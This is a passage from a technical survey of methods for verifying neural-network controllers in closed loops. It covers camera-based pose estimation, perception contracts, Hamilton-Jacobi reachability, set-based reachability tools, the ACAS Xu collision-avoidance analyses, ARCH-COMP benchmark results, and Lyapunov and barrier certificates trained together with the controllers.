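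The calculation also has gaps. It sets δ to zero because no two poses on the grid gave the same image, although the paper explains that poses close enough together must give the same image. It takes L_c to be 1, but an arbitrarily small movement can flip a pixel from black to white, so strictly no finite constant exists. The value of L_e for the sign, 0.165, is hard to reconcile with the network's accuracy. Two black-and-white images of 640 × 480 pixels differ by at most 554 in Euclidean distance, so a network with that L_e could produce estimates spanning only about 91 millimetres, while the distance to the sign varies by about a metre. Until someone resolves these points, the figures are better evidence of thorough testing on synthetic images than of a proved worst case.

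Even a complete proof would assume a clean black-and-white image as input. To produce such images from real camera data, the team had to average ten frames, apply a brightness threshold and remove small specks. The theorem excludes large obstructions and image-wide changes in illumination, so these earlier processing steps would have to handle the effects of glare and rain.

Estornell and colleagues allow several objects to move in different ways. They cut the scene into parts and give each part a mask and a motion that depends on the state. In the Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm, the first link rotates, and the second rotates while its pivot moves with the end of the first. If a link of brightness 0.9 covers between 20 and 60 percent of a pixel over some range of angles, against a background of 0.1, the pixel's brightness lies between 0.26 and 0.58. A pixel that the link can't reach doesn't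 change. The method expresses these brightness limits as linear functions of the motion, blends the parts into one image, and passes the result through the controller with CROWN-style bounds.

Bounding the 100 × 100 colour image at one time step took 4 seconds for a pendulum, 17 for a pole balanced on a cart and 26 for the Acrobot. The resulting limits on the state were useful for several steps, but they loosened with time and tended to be looser for larger images. The experiments did not include lighting changes, and the method needs a scene that divides cleanly into parts.

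Estimators for runway landing can also use a network to mark the pixel positions of known points, called keypoints, such as the runway's corners. A geometric calculation then turns these positions into a pose. If a runway edge spans 40 pixels and each of its two corners can be off by one pixel, the measured width may be 42 pixels, which makes the runway appear 5 percent closer than it is. If both corners shift by one pixel in the same direction, the width stays the same. Both cases satisfy the same separate limits on the two corners, so *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies keypoint detectors against joint specifications. It also notes that few studies work directly with camera images, because the images are high-dimensional and unstructured.

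### Describing the errors instead of the images

A perception contract specifies a bound on the estimator's error at each state, for example |x̂ − x| ≤ c(x). The proof for the rest of the loop assumes only this inequality, so it doesn't need a model of the image. Hsieh and colleagues (2022) and Astorga and colleagues (2023) developed versions of this idea for vision-based control.

The error limit can be looser where the controller has room to recover. The bound by Dean and colleagues already has this form, since it lets the error grow with distance from the training data. In the example loop, the contract |e| ≤ 0.1 + 0.4|x| keeps the final deviation within 0.32. At the edge of the domain it permits an error of 0.5, twice the uniform limit of 0.25 that kept the deviation within 0.35. An engineer can therefore work backwards from the control requirement to the accuracy that the camera system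 needs at each state. The engineer must still show that the estimator meets the contract on real images, and Santa Cruz and colleagues note that contract methods generally provide only probabilistic guarantees for this step.

Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and network with probabilities from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each answer for each true class. For example, if the network is correct on 95 percent of test images taken left of the runway centreline, the model assigns a 5 percent chance to a wrong reading when the aircraft is there. A standard program for analysing random processes then computes the chance that the aircraft leaves the runway.

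The result depends on whether errors in successive images are independent. If they are, the probability of two wrong readings in a row is 0.25 percent. If glare causes the errors and lasts for both images, the probability can be as high as 5 percent. The table does not show whether errors are independent, and its percentages apply only to conditions like those in the test set.

### Finding the states from which errors lead to failure

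Given a set of possible errors, one can compute the states from which the worst sequence of errors leads to failure. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) does this for a controller that receives x + e instead of the true state x, with fixed limits on each component of e. The paper defines a margin l(x) that is positive at acceptable states and zero or negative at failure states. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the loop reaches from x under the most harmful errors, so every state with V(x) > 0 is safe.

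In the example loop, let failure mean |x| ≥ 1, so that l(x) = 1 − |x|. With k steps left,

V₀(x) = l(x),  Vₖ(x) = min( l(x), min over e of Vₖ₋₁(0.5x − 0.7e) )

If the error can reach 0.8, one step can lead to failure from any state with |x| ≥ 0.88. Two steps can do so from |x| ≥ 0.64, and three from |x| ≥ 0.16. Four steps can lead to failure even from the target, because the worst errors drive the state from 0 to 0.56, 0.84, 0.98 and then 1.05. With errors of at most 0.7, just below the earlier invariance limit of 0.714, the calculation gives no unsafe states inside the interval.

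In continuous time, the recursion becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, which a computer solves backwards in time on a grid of states. At each grid point, it must find the error that reduces V fastest. For a simple steering law, this is the largest allowed error in the direction that turns the aircraft the wrong way. If the controller is a neural network, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the commands that the errors could cause, and assume the most harmful command within those bounds. This method may classify safe states as unsafe, but the bounds include every harmful command that the errors could cause.

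Their first experiment again uses the taxiing aircraft, with gentler steering than in the TaxiNet study. They measured the estimator's errors on a test set of simulator images and chose error limits that contain a given share of them. With limits that contain up to 99.68 percent of the observed errors, an aircraft that starts on the centreline provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds. Each calculation took at most two seconds. With limits that contain 99.7 percent, the proof fails for this controller, though other steering gains remain safe. A controller that reacts too strongly to the estimated position overcorrects and steers the aircraft off the runway, and one that reacts too strongly to the estimated heading lets the aircraft drift off while it appears to be aligned.

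About one observed error in 300 is outside the largest limits for which the proof holds. If the aircraft took one image per second, as in the original benchmark, and such errors were independent, about 6 percent of 20-second runs would contain at least one. The proof does not apply to those runs, but a single large error does not necessarily cause a failure, because the analysis allows for the worst errors within the limits throughout the run.

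The second experiment simulates a lunar rover that navigates in the dark. Its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second along each axis until it switches on its headlights, which resets the error to zero. Lin and colleagues compared a model predictive controller with a network trained to imitate it. The network's unsafe set was consistently larger, partly because the network imitated the controller imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its commands were loose. Random simulation did much worse than the analysis, missing many of the predictive controller's unsafe states even with 10,000 runs from each grid state. The team also computed how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, and used this to switch on the lights only when necessary.

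In a simplified rover problem, NNV 2.0, a common tool that tracks sets of states, found unsafe sets 1.9 to 3.2 times larger than the Hamilton-Jacobi method did. The Hamilton-Jacobi method's tighter result requires a grid that grows exponentially with the number of states. With 100 points per axis, the rover's three states and time need 100 million points, and the Mini Wheelbot's ten states alone would need 10²⁰. The numerical solution is also an approximation, so a strict proof would need a bound on the grid error.

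### Whether the uncertainty has only moved

All these methods arguably move the uncertainty from the network into an assumption about images or errors, and the researchers largely concede this. Cai and colleagues write that safety with a GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world, and Lin and colleagues take the error limits in their taxiing proof from test images.

Engineers can test a stated assumption separately from the control loop. They can record images along with the true position from a better instrument, then check each image against the camera model or the estimator's error on it against the contract. This requires only single frames, whereas a test of the whole loop has to produce the sequences of errors that lead to a failure. Santa Cruz and colleagues compared their model's images of the road sign with pictures from a real camera and report a close resemblance. To support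 the proof, such a comparison has to count the pixels that differ, because the theorem allows only a limited number of wrong pixels.

A network may respond differently to two images that a person could hardly tell apart, so it is not enough for generated images to look like simulator frames. Akinwande and colleagues also compared the estimator's distance estimates for the two sets of images.

The reply is sound within limits, but the tested assumption becomes the weakest part of the guarantee. If 3,000 independent test images contain no violation, one can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.1 percent of images from the same conditions violate the assumption. At 20 images per second, a rate of 0.1 percent would still mean a violation every 50 seconds on average. The bound also does not cover weather, paint or lighting absent from the test images, so such systems also need run-time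 monitors for unfamiliar images.

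## Following the closed loop over a finite time

A bound on a network's output covers a single step, but in a closed loop each output affects the next input. Reachability analysis follows the loop through time by computing the reachable set, which contains every state the loop can occupy at a given time from a given set of starting states. The Hamilton-Jacobi method solves a similar problem on a grid, which becomes too large for plants with more than a few state variables. Other tools avoid the grid by describing a set of states with one formula.

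The exact reachable set rarely has a simple shape, so these tools compute an enclosure, a simpler set that contains it. If the enclosure avoids every unsafe state, the loop cannot reach one during the time analysed. If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe states, the result is "unknown", because the loop may never reach the states in the overlap.

### One control period at a time

A digital controller usually reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command constant in between. Reachability tools repeat this cycle with sets in place of single states:

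1. Enclose the starting states in a simple set, such as a box.
2. Bound the commands that the network can issue for states in that set, for example by bound propagation.
3. Integrate the plant's equations over one control period, for every state in the set and every possible command. The enclosure also has to cover the moments between readings, since a collision can happen then.
4. Check the enclosure against the requirement, then return to step 2 with the set at the end of the period.

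The enclosure can grow quickly if the tool forgets how the command depends on the state. The example loop shows this:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7x̂(k)

Suppose the state x starts in [−1, 1] and the estimator's error e is at most 0.1 in magnitude, so the estimate x̂ lies in [−1.1, 1.1]. A tool that keeps only these two intervals has to allow for x = 1 together with x̂ = −1.1, so it bounds the next state by ±(1.2 + 0.77) = ±1.97. This bound is loose because the estimator never outputs −1.1 when the state is 1. A tool that records x̂ = x + e obtains 0.5x − 0.7e for the next state, which lies within ±0.57.

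The difference increases at every step. An enclosure of ±r becomes ±(1.9r + 0.07) at the next step if the calculation leaves out the dependence, and ±(0.5r + 0.07) if it includes it. Starting from ±1, the two enclosures after ten steps are ±661 and ±0.141. If a verifier has proved the error limit only on [−1, 1], the looser calculation can't continue past the first step, because its enclosure then extends to 1.97, where the error has no proven limit.

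Enclosures also grow when the chosen shape fits the true set badly, which is called the wrapping effect. Suppose a plant has two state variables, its starting states fill an upright square, and each step rotates the state by 45 degrees about the square's centre. After one step the square is the same size, but the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. If the tool rotates the previous box and draws a new upright box around it at every step, the box is 16 times as wide after eight steps, even though the true set is back where it started.

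### What each set shape preserves

Each line segment in a zonotope can be written as a fixed vector times a symbol between −1 and 1. In the example loop, x = α₁ and x̂ = α₁ + 0.1α₂, so

1.2α₁ − 0.7(α₁ + 0.1α₂) = 0.5α₁ − 0.07α₂

The shared symbol α₁ preserves the dependence, and the result is again ±0.57. Rotating a zonotope also adds no error, which avoids the wrapping effect for linear plants. But zonotopes record only linear relationships. If x lies in [−1, 1], the tightest zonotope enclosure of x² is 0.5 ± 0.5 with a new symbol, which bounds x + x² between −1 and 2, although the true minimum is −0.25.

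A star set adds linear inequalities between the symbols, such as α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.5. This lets a tool cut the set exactly where a ReLU switches and pass each part through the unit without error. For a ReLU network and a linear plant, this gives the exact reachable set at each control step. But each cut can double the number of parts, so a large starting set requires much more computation.

A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that contains the remaining error. It can store x + x² exactly, so it preserves curved relationships too. Its weakness is that the error interval doesn't record what the error depends on and tends to grow.

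*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tools combine these shapes. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of symbols. CROWN-Reach bounds the network with lines, as CROWN does, and combines those lines symbolically with Taylor models of the plant. immrax builds a larger system of equations, and a single trajectory of that system bounds the reachable set. NNV uses star sets.

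JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it must convert between them in every control period. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* explains that a simple conversion loses dependencies each time, and that the accumulated error quickly makes the result useless. The paper presents an algorithm for linking the two representations. *POLAR-Express* (2023) instead carries Taylor models through the network layer by layer. In its own comparison with six other tools, it was the most efficient and gave the tightest sets.

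### ACAS Xu from single advisories to whole encounters

The ACAS Xu networks show how much an open-loop proof can leave out. Developers first replaced the lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with one network. To make lookups faster, they then used 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no action, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

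Developers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In 2017, *Reluplex* reported results for ten open-loop properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
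| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |
| Three other checks for consistent advice in a region | 1 each | Proved |

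The team judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advisory. The violation in the second-last row was a real disagreement with the lookup table, and the team planned to fix it by retraining. Checking the first property alone took 4.6 days of computing. The solver used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the paper states that its safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

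Each property describes one calculation by one network. For example, the proofs for an intruder directly ahead show that the network commands a turn, but not that the turn is in the right direction or early enough, or that the next advisory will not reverse it. *Reluplex* proved that certain inputs cannot produce certain wrong advisories, which is weaker than proving that the aircraft will avoid a collision. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) later argued for a more principled way to choose the properties a network must satisfy.

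Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop under assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft carrying ACAS Xu (the ownship) follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A system that fails under these conditions cannot be safe in general.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. A state is unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation left. They divided these states into 1,267,200 cells by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and vertical motion. For each cell, their program computes the exact set of states that could have led to it one second earlier. This calculation is linear because the ownship turns at a constant rate during that second. The program then rounds the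 earlier states to a finite grid, runs the network on each grid point, and keeps the states where the network would have commanded that turn. It repeats the calculation from those states. If no states remain, the loop cannot reach the cell. If the search gets back to a separation of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is still inactive, it has found a complete path to a collision.

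Rounding the inputs removes the need to bound the network, because the program only has to run the network on a finite number of inputs. But a proof then applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way. A collision path found with rounding may not exist without it, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original networks.

The search usually took less than a minute to find collisions in the original system. In one case, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the advisories turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped from −180 to 180 degrees. These values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause.

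Random simulation finds some of these failures but misses the more extreme ones. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude, with an average of about 17 collisions per batch. The fastest ownship in these collisions flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. With changing vertical separation, the average fell to 0.07 collisions per batch, so most batches would have contained no collisions.

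Bak and Tran did prove that the system with rounding has no collisions when the ownship's speed is restricted to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes. The search again found a collision at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and that collision also occurred without rounding.

Even the restricted proof has a gap, because it checks the separation only once per second. Two aircraft flying toward each other at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide unsafe zone in 0.42 seconds. Bak and Tran note that standard methods for enlarging the sets could extend the analysis to continuous time. Their results apply to an early prototype of the networks, so they do not show that a later version of ACAS Xu is unsafe.

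An earlier study of HorizontalCAS, a similar but simpler system, took 227 processor-hours to prove safety for one fixed pair of speeds. The backward search took 61 seconds for the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds. However, the earlier method can account for sensor errors and pilot delay, which the backward search leaves out.

### What the closed-loop tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify dynamical systems, and it has had a category for neural controllers since 2019. In 2026, teams ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, choosing the settings for each benchmark by hand. The organisers did not rank the results. The table gives the widths of the starting sets and the number of control periods. All the figures are from Sasaki and colleagues.

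| Benchmark | Plant states | Hidden layers × units | Starting set | Horizon | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | Positions 20 and 1, speeds 0.2 | 5 s, 50 periods | All four tools proved it in 0.1–3.2 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | Positions 0.05, angle and speed 0.01 | 10 s, 50 periods | Three proved it in 7–11 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 0.01 in every state | 3 s, 30 periods | Three proved it in 3–7 s |
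| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | Positions 0.2, others exact | 6 s, 30 periods | CROWN-Reach took 135 s, CORA 412 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | Positions 0.2, others exact | 6 s, 30 periods | All four proved it in 2–33 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 0.8 in six states, others exact | 5 s, 50 periods | CORA took 33 s, CROWN-Reach 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | Positions 36, speeds 0.56 | 40 s, 40 periods | No tool proved it |

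None of the networks has more than a thousand units or five hidden layers, so they are much smaller than those verifiers can handle when they analyze a network alone. The starting sets are also small. The quadrotor, for example, always starts exactly level and without any rotation. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor benchmark only with a starting set a hundredth of the specified width in each of the six state variables that vary.

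Larger starting sets take longer to verify because the tools have to split them into smaller boxes. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 boxes. In the attitude control benchmark, covering a range of 1 in all six states with boxes 0.01 wide would take 10¹² boxes. At 3.2 seconds per box, a single computer would need about 100,000 years to check them all. The tools can probably handle somewhat wider boxes than the benchmark uses, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of states.

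CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, has only four state variables, but most of the tools failed to verify it. Its controller updates every 0.02 seconds, so the ten-second horizon contains 500 control periods. If each period added 1 percent to the enclosure's width, the final enclosure would be 145 times too wide, while the requirement allows a deviation of only 0.001. CORA found a proof after reducing the starting set to 40 percent of its width in each direction, or about 2.6 percent of its volume.

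The docking benchmark has remained unsolved for years. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear requirement, a speed limit that rises with distance from the target. The starting set also leaves very little margin. At the corner nearest the target, the limit is 0.403 and the spacecraft's speed can be 0.396, so even a slightly loose enclosure crosses the limit. JuliaReach proved a version of the benchmark with half the range of starting speeds.

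One failing run is enough to refute a claim, so three tools needed only 2 to 7 seconds to refute the requirement for an airplane model with 12 states. CORA simulates random runs to look for violations. If a run fails, CORA computes a rigorous enclosure of it, because an ordinary simulation has numerical errors and can't prove the violation by itself.

Training can make proofs easier too. The second navigation controller learned from whole sets of states instead of single points. This cut CORA's time from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds, with the same plant, starting set and network size.

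VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend, shows why a failed property needs interpretation. The ownship starts about 130 feet above the intruder and descends towards it at one of four rates. It must keep more than 100 feet of vertical separation at each of the next ten seconds. The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools tested only two strategies, always choosing the middle value and always choosing the value that brings the aircraft closest together.

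CORA and CROWN-Reach proved three of the eight resulting cases and refuted five. No network could have passed at the steepest descent, 28.5 feet per second, because even if the pilot immediately accelerates upwards at a third of gravity, the maximum allowed, a separation of 133 feet shrinks to 97 feet after two seconds.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 competition, which used the same benchmarks and hardware and included NNV as a fifth tool. The tools that returned in 2026 settled essentially the same cases. The main change was that JuliaReach became faster, cutting one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. Tighter enclosures also reduce splitting. For the single pendulum in 2025, NNV needed 1,400 boxes and 99 seconds, while JuliaReach needed 12 boxes and 11 seconds.

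The 2025 results also depended on how a tool modelled the controller's timing. immrax models the network as updating its command continuously, while the other tools hold each command until the next reading. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that this changed the results on two benchmarks. In one, a pendulum that starts up to 1.175 radians from upright must be within 1 radian after half a second. Other tools proved this for a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds. With continuous updates, a run from the corner of the starting set is not yet within 1 radian at half a second. For the second benchmark, attitude control, the evidence is inconsistent, since the results table lists a violation but the description of immrax's run reports a proof.

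### Spacecraft that arrive at different times

The ARCH-COMP benchmarks set fixed time limits, but the time a spacecraft guided by a network takes to reach its target may depend on where it starts. *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) therefore analyses the state at an event, such as the closest approach to a target, instead of at a fixed time.

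One method inserts the network into the spacecraft's equations of motion and integrates them with polynomials in place of numbers. This gives the later state as a polynomial in the deviation from a chosen starting state. The method then treats time as another variable and defines an event by an equation, for example that the distance to the target has stopped decreasing. Inverting the polynomials gives the time of the event for each starting state, and substituting this time gives the state at the event. Bounds on the final polynomial then limit quantities such as the smallest distance to the target.

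A polynomial is accurate only near the point it is expanded around. For one variable, a polynomial of order n has an error of at most C·rⁿ⁺¹ at distances up to r, where C depends on the next derivative. Halving r reduces this bound by a factor of at least 2ⁿ⁺¹, or 64 for a fifth-order polynomial. The method therefore splits the starting set wherever the error is too large and computes a new polynomial for each part. *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (2018) had used such polynomials near a single reference trajectory, and automatic splitting extends them to a much larger set of starting states.

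Evans and Armellin apply the method to a two-dimensional rendezvous and to a transfer from Earth to Mars. ESA's *Mission Analysis* describes a project that uses the same approach. The method requires smooth equations and a smooth controller, so it does not directly apply to a ReLU network, whose output is not smooth where its linear pieces meet.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on how the errors are bounded. C involves the largest derivative over a whole region, so an estimate based on the polynomial's coefficients would not be a strict bound. Evans and Armellin integrate the motion with a Runge-Kutta method, and such methods normally estimate their numerical error without guaranteeing a bound on it. A strict proof would need guaranteed bounds on both errors, such as the error interval in a Taylor model.

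## Certificates that hold for unlimited time

A reachability proof covers only as many steps as the tool has computed. That may be enough for a docking manoeuvre, but a car's cruise control has to remain safe however long the trip lasts. A certificate removes the time limit by using a function of the state that must satisfy inequalities about a single step or, in continuous time, about the rate of change at a single moment. If the inequalities hold throughout a region that the state cannot leave, they hold at every later step.

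### Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and contraction metrics

A Lyapunov function V measures how far the loop is from its target, much as stored energy measures how far a pendulum is from rest. Write the closed loop as x(k+1) = g(x(k)), with its target at zero. V must satisfy

V(0) = 0,  V(x) > 0 for every other x,  V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1. V then shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step, so the state converges to the target. If the inequalities hold only on a domain D, the conclusion applies to starting states in a set of the form V(x) < ρ that lies in D and that the state cannot leave. Such a set is part of the region of attraction, which contains every starting state from which the loop converges.

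A barrier function B separates the states that the loop can reach from the unsafe ones:

B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state,  B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state,  B(g(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0

These inequalities prove that the loop never enters an unsafe state, but not that it approaches the target. The earlier invariance proof for [−1, 1] amounts to using B(x) = x² − 1.

A contraction metric M(x) compares two runs of the same loop. In continuous time, let J(x) be the matrix of partial derivatives of the closed loop's equations, and let Ṁ be the rate at which M changes along the motion. The condition is

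M·J + Jᵀ·M + Ṁ ≤ −2c·M

which means that the left side minus the right side has no positive eigenvalue. If this holds along the shortest path between two runs for as long as they last, the distance between them, measured with M, shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). The condition does not mention a target, so it does not determine where the runs end up.

For a loop with one state and discrete steps, the simplest version of the contraction condition is that the slope of g stays below 1 in absolute value. With the estimator that has a false equilibrium at 0.8, the loop's slope is 0.5 both near zero and inside the faulty stretch, so nearby runs converge in both places, but to different states. Contraction fails on the steep ramps at the edges of the faulty stretch, where the slope's absolute value is far above 1. It must fail somewhere between the two equilibria, because contraction would move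 them closer together, while equilibria by definition don't move.

Estimation errors prevent the example loop from satisfying the Lyapunov inequality everywhere. For errors of at most ε,

|x(k+1)| ≤ 0.5·|x(k)| + 0.7ε

The right-hand side is below |x(k)| exactly when |x(k)| > 1.4ε, so V = x² decreases at every state further than 1.4ε from the target. Within that distance V can increase, since an error of ε moves the state from 0 to a distance of 0.7ε. But the next state is then at most 0.7ε + 0.7ε = 1.4ε from the target, so the state stays within 1.4ε from then on. This argument gives the same ultimate bound as before without summing a series, which makes it useful for nonlinear plants, where such a series is rarely available.

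### The gap at the target

Even with an exact estimate, which makes the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k), a verifier cannot confirm by computing bounds that V = x² strictly decreases everywhere. V falls by 0.75x² per step, which is zero at the target. Excluding that point does not help, because verifiers work with boxes. On a box from a to b, with a above zero, the simplest bounds put the new value of V at 0.25b² or less and the old value at a² or more, which proves a decrease only if b is less than 2a. Each box can therefore cover less than half of the remaining distance to zero, so no finite number of boxes reaches zero. Better bounds allow larger boxes, but the margin still shrinks to zero near the target and eventually falls below the computer's rounding error.

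One remedy is to leave out a small region around the target. The verifier proves the decrease outside it, and a separate check shows that a state inside cannot jump far out. Together they prove that the state ends up close to the target, but not that it converges. A numerical tolerance has a similar effect. The example code by Li and colleagues requires V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) to stay below one millionth. If the state remains in the verified region, V eventually falls to 0.00001 or less, which for V = x² means a distance of about 0.003. Without the term 0.1·V(x), the same tolerance would let V rise by almost a millionth at every step.

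A local linear argument closes the gap completely. Suppose the loop is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + x(k)². The change in V = x² is then

x²·((0.5 + x)² − 1)

The bracket equals −0.75 at the target and stays negative for x between −1.5 and 0.5, so V falls at every nonzero state in that range. With several state variables, one finds a quadratic V that falls for the linear part of the loop, bounds the effect of the remaining terms on a small ball around the target, and uses the verifier everywhere else. If several linear pieces of a ReLU network meet at the target, the proof must cover each piece.

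The target must also be a resting point of the loop. A trained network usually outputs a slightly wrong command there, and in the example loop an error of 0.01 would move the resting point to 0.02. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) subtract the network's output at the target, so the command there is exactly right for any weights. They also set the verifier, α,β-CROWN, to split boxes at the target, where the inequality has the least margin.

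### Training a controller together with its certificate

No general formula gives V for a nonlinear plant with a neural controller, so researchers train V along with the controller. They start with an initial version of both and search for a counterexample, a state where V does not fall fast enough. In the loop with the false equilibrium, x = 0.8 is a counterexample because V = x² stays at 0.64 there. The training algorithm adds the counterexample to its data and adjusts the weights to reduce the violation, and the search starts again. When the search finds no more counterexamples, a sound verifier checks the whole region.

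Chang and colleagues (2019) and Dai and colleagues (2021) used exact solvers to guide training. According to Yang and colleagues, the satisfiability solvers that Chang's group used could handle only simple controllers. The mixed-integer solvers that Dai's group used could handle more dimensions, but required a piecewise-linear approximation of the plant. Yang and colleagues instead search for counterexamples with gradient steps, which take little computation but can miss some. Missed counterexamples don't weaken the final proof, because α,β-CROWN still checks every state in the region after training.

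They also changed the inequality that the verifier has to prove. The set V(x) < ρ depends on V, but most verifiers need a fixed box D. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout D, then took the largest set V(x) < ρ that fits inside it. This makes training harder than necessary, because V has to fall even at states that the final claim doesn't cover. It also leaves a gap in discrete time, because the state can jump out of the box to a point where V is small but the inequality hasn't been checked.

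Yang and colleagues require that at every state in the box D, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in D. The certified set is every state in D with V(x) < ρ, including corners that the older method excludes. A bisection search finds the largest ρ for which the proof succeeds. In their example, a plant with two state variables moves straight towards the target and V is the squared distance. The new method certifies a whole square, which is 27 percent larger than the circle inside it that the older method certifies. The difference grows with dimension, and a six-dimensional cube has 12 times the volume of the ball inside it.

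A controller that satisfies the inequality at every state can still be hard to verify if the verifier's bounds on the violation are loose. Certified training addresses this by including those bounds in the training objective. The algorithm divides the region into boxes, computes an upper bound on the violation over each box, and adjusts the weights to lower these bounds. Once every bound is at or below zero, training has also proved that the inequality holds throughout the region. However, loose bounds can make the algorithm reject good controllers in favour of ones that are easier to bound. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) combines certified training with splitting the boxes, both for controllers that receive the true state and for those that rely on a learned observer.

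### When the controller sees only an estimate

Yang and colleagues describe their work as the first to train and verify a neural controller and a neural observer together for general nonlinear plants. In their observer, a network computes the correction to the state estimate from the difference between the actual and predicted readings. The observer subtracts the network's output for a difference of zero, so the correction is zero when the readings match, and a correct estimate stays correct. The controller receives the newest reading as well as the estimate, so it can respond differently to two states with the same estimate.

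A proof for such a loop needs more variables than the plant has states. Suppose an observer in the example loop halves its error e at every step. If the state x is at its target of 0 and e = 1, the controller reacts to a nonexistent deviation and moves the state to −0.7. Any function of x alone that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere must rise at this step. However, the pair (x, e) determines the next pair, and V = x² + e² falls at every step, in this case from 1 to 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74.

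The estimation error has as many components as the state, so the number of dimensions doubles. A pendulum has two states, its angle and speed, so the proof covers four variables. With ten pieces per axis, it needs 10,000 boxes instead of 100. The Mini Wheelbot has ten states, so its proof would cover twenty variables. The bounds on each box also become looser, because the function to verify now contains the observer network and a second copy of the plant's equations, which the observer uses to make its prediction.

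Yang and colleagues certified a pendulum whose only sensor measures its angle, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The pendulum's motor can produce a third of the torque needed to hold the arm horizontal, so it can hold the arm still only within 19.5 degrees of upright and has to use the arm's momentum farther out. The proof assumes that the initial state is the only uncertainty. Near the target, sensor noise would keep V from decreasing, as the estimator's error does in the example loop, so the result would be an ultimate bound instead of convergence.

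### Finding the region of attraction

Counterexamples and training samples are useful only if they come from the right part of the state space. Suppose the region of attraction is a ball whose radius is half the distance from the centre of the search box to its sides. A random sample from the box has about a 20 percent chance of falling inside the ball with two state variables, but only about a two in a million chance with ten. A training algorithm that samples at random would then draw almost only states from which the system cannot converge.

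*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (2025) addresses this with a theorem by Zubov, who showed how to choose V so that it reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. In continuous time, such a V satisfies

V̇ = −p(x)·(1 − V)

where p is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Consider the plant ẋ = −x + x³, which converges to zero from any start between −1 and 1 and diverges from starts further out. For V = x²,

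V̇ = 2x·(−x + x³) = −2x²·(1 − x²)

so Zubov's equation holds with p(x) = 2x², and V equals 1 at exactly x = −1 and x = 1. An ordinary Lyapunov function can be multiplied by any positive constant and remain valid, so its value does not reveal where the region ends.

In the first stage of the 2025 method, a network learns an approximate solution of this equation together with a mostly working controller. The algorithm selects training states by taking gradient steps guided by the network's current values. It also enlarges the training box as it learns, so the size of the initial box does not limit the region. The learned function must be refined before it can serve as a certificate.

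### Certified contraction

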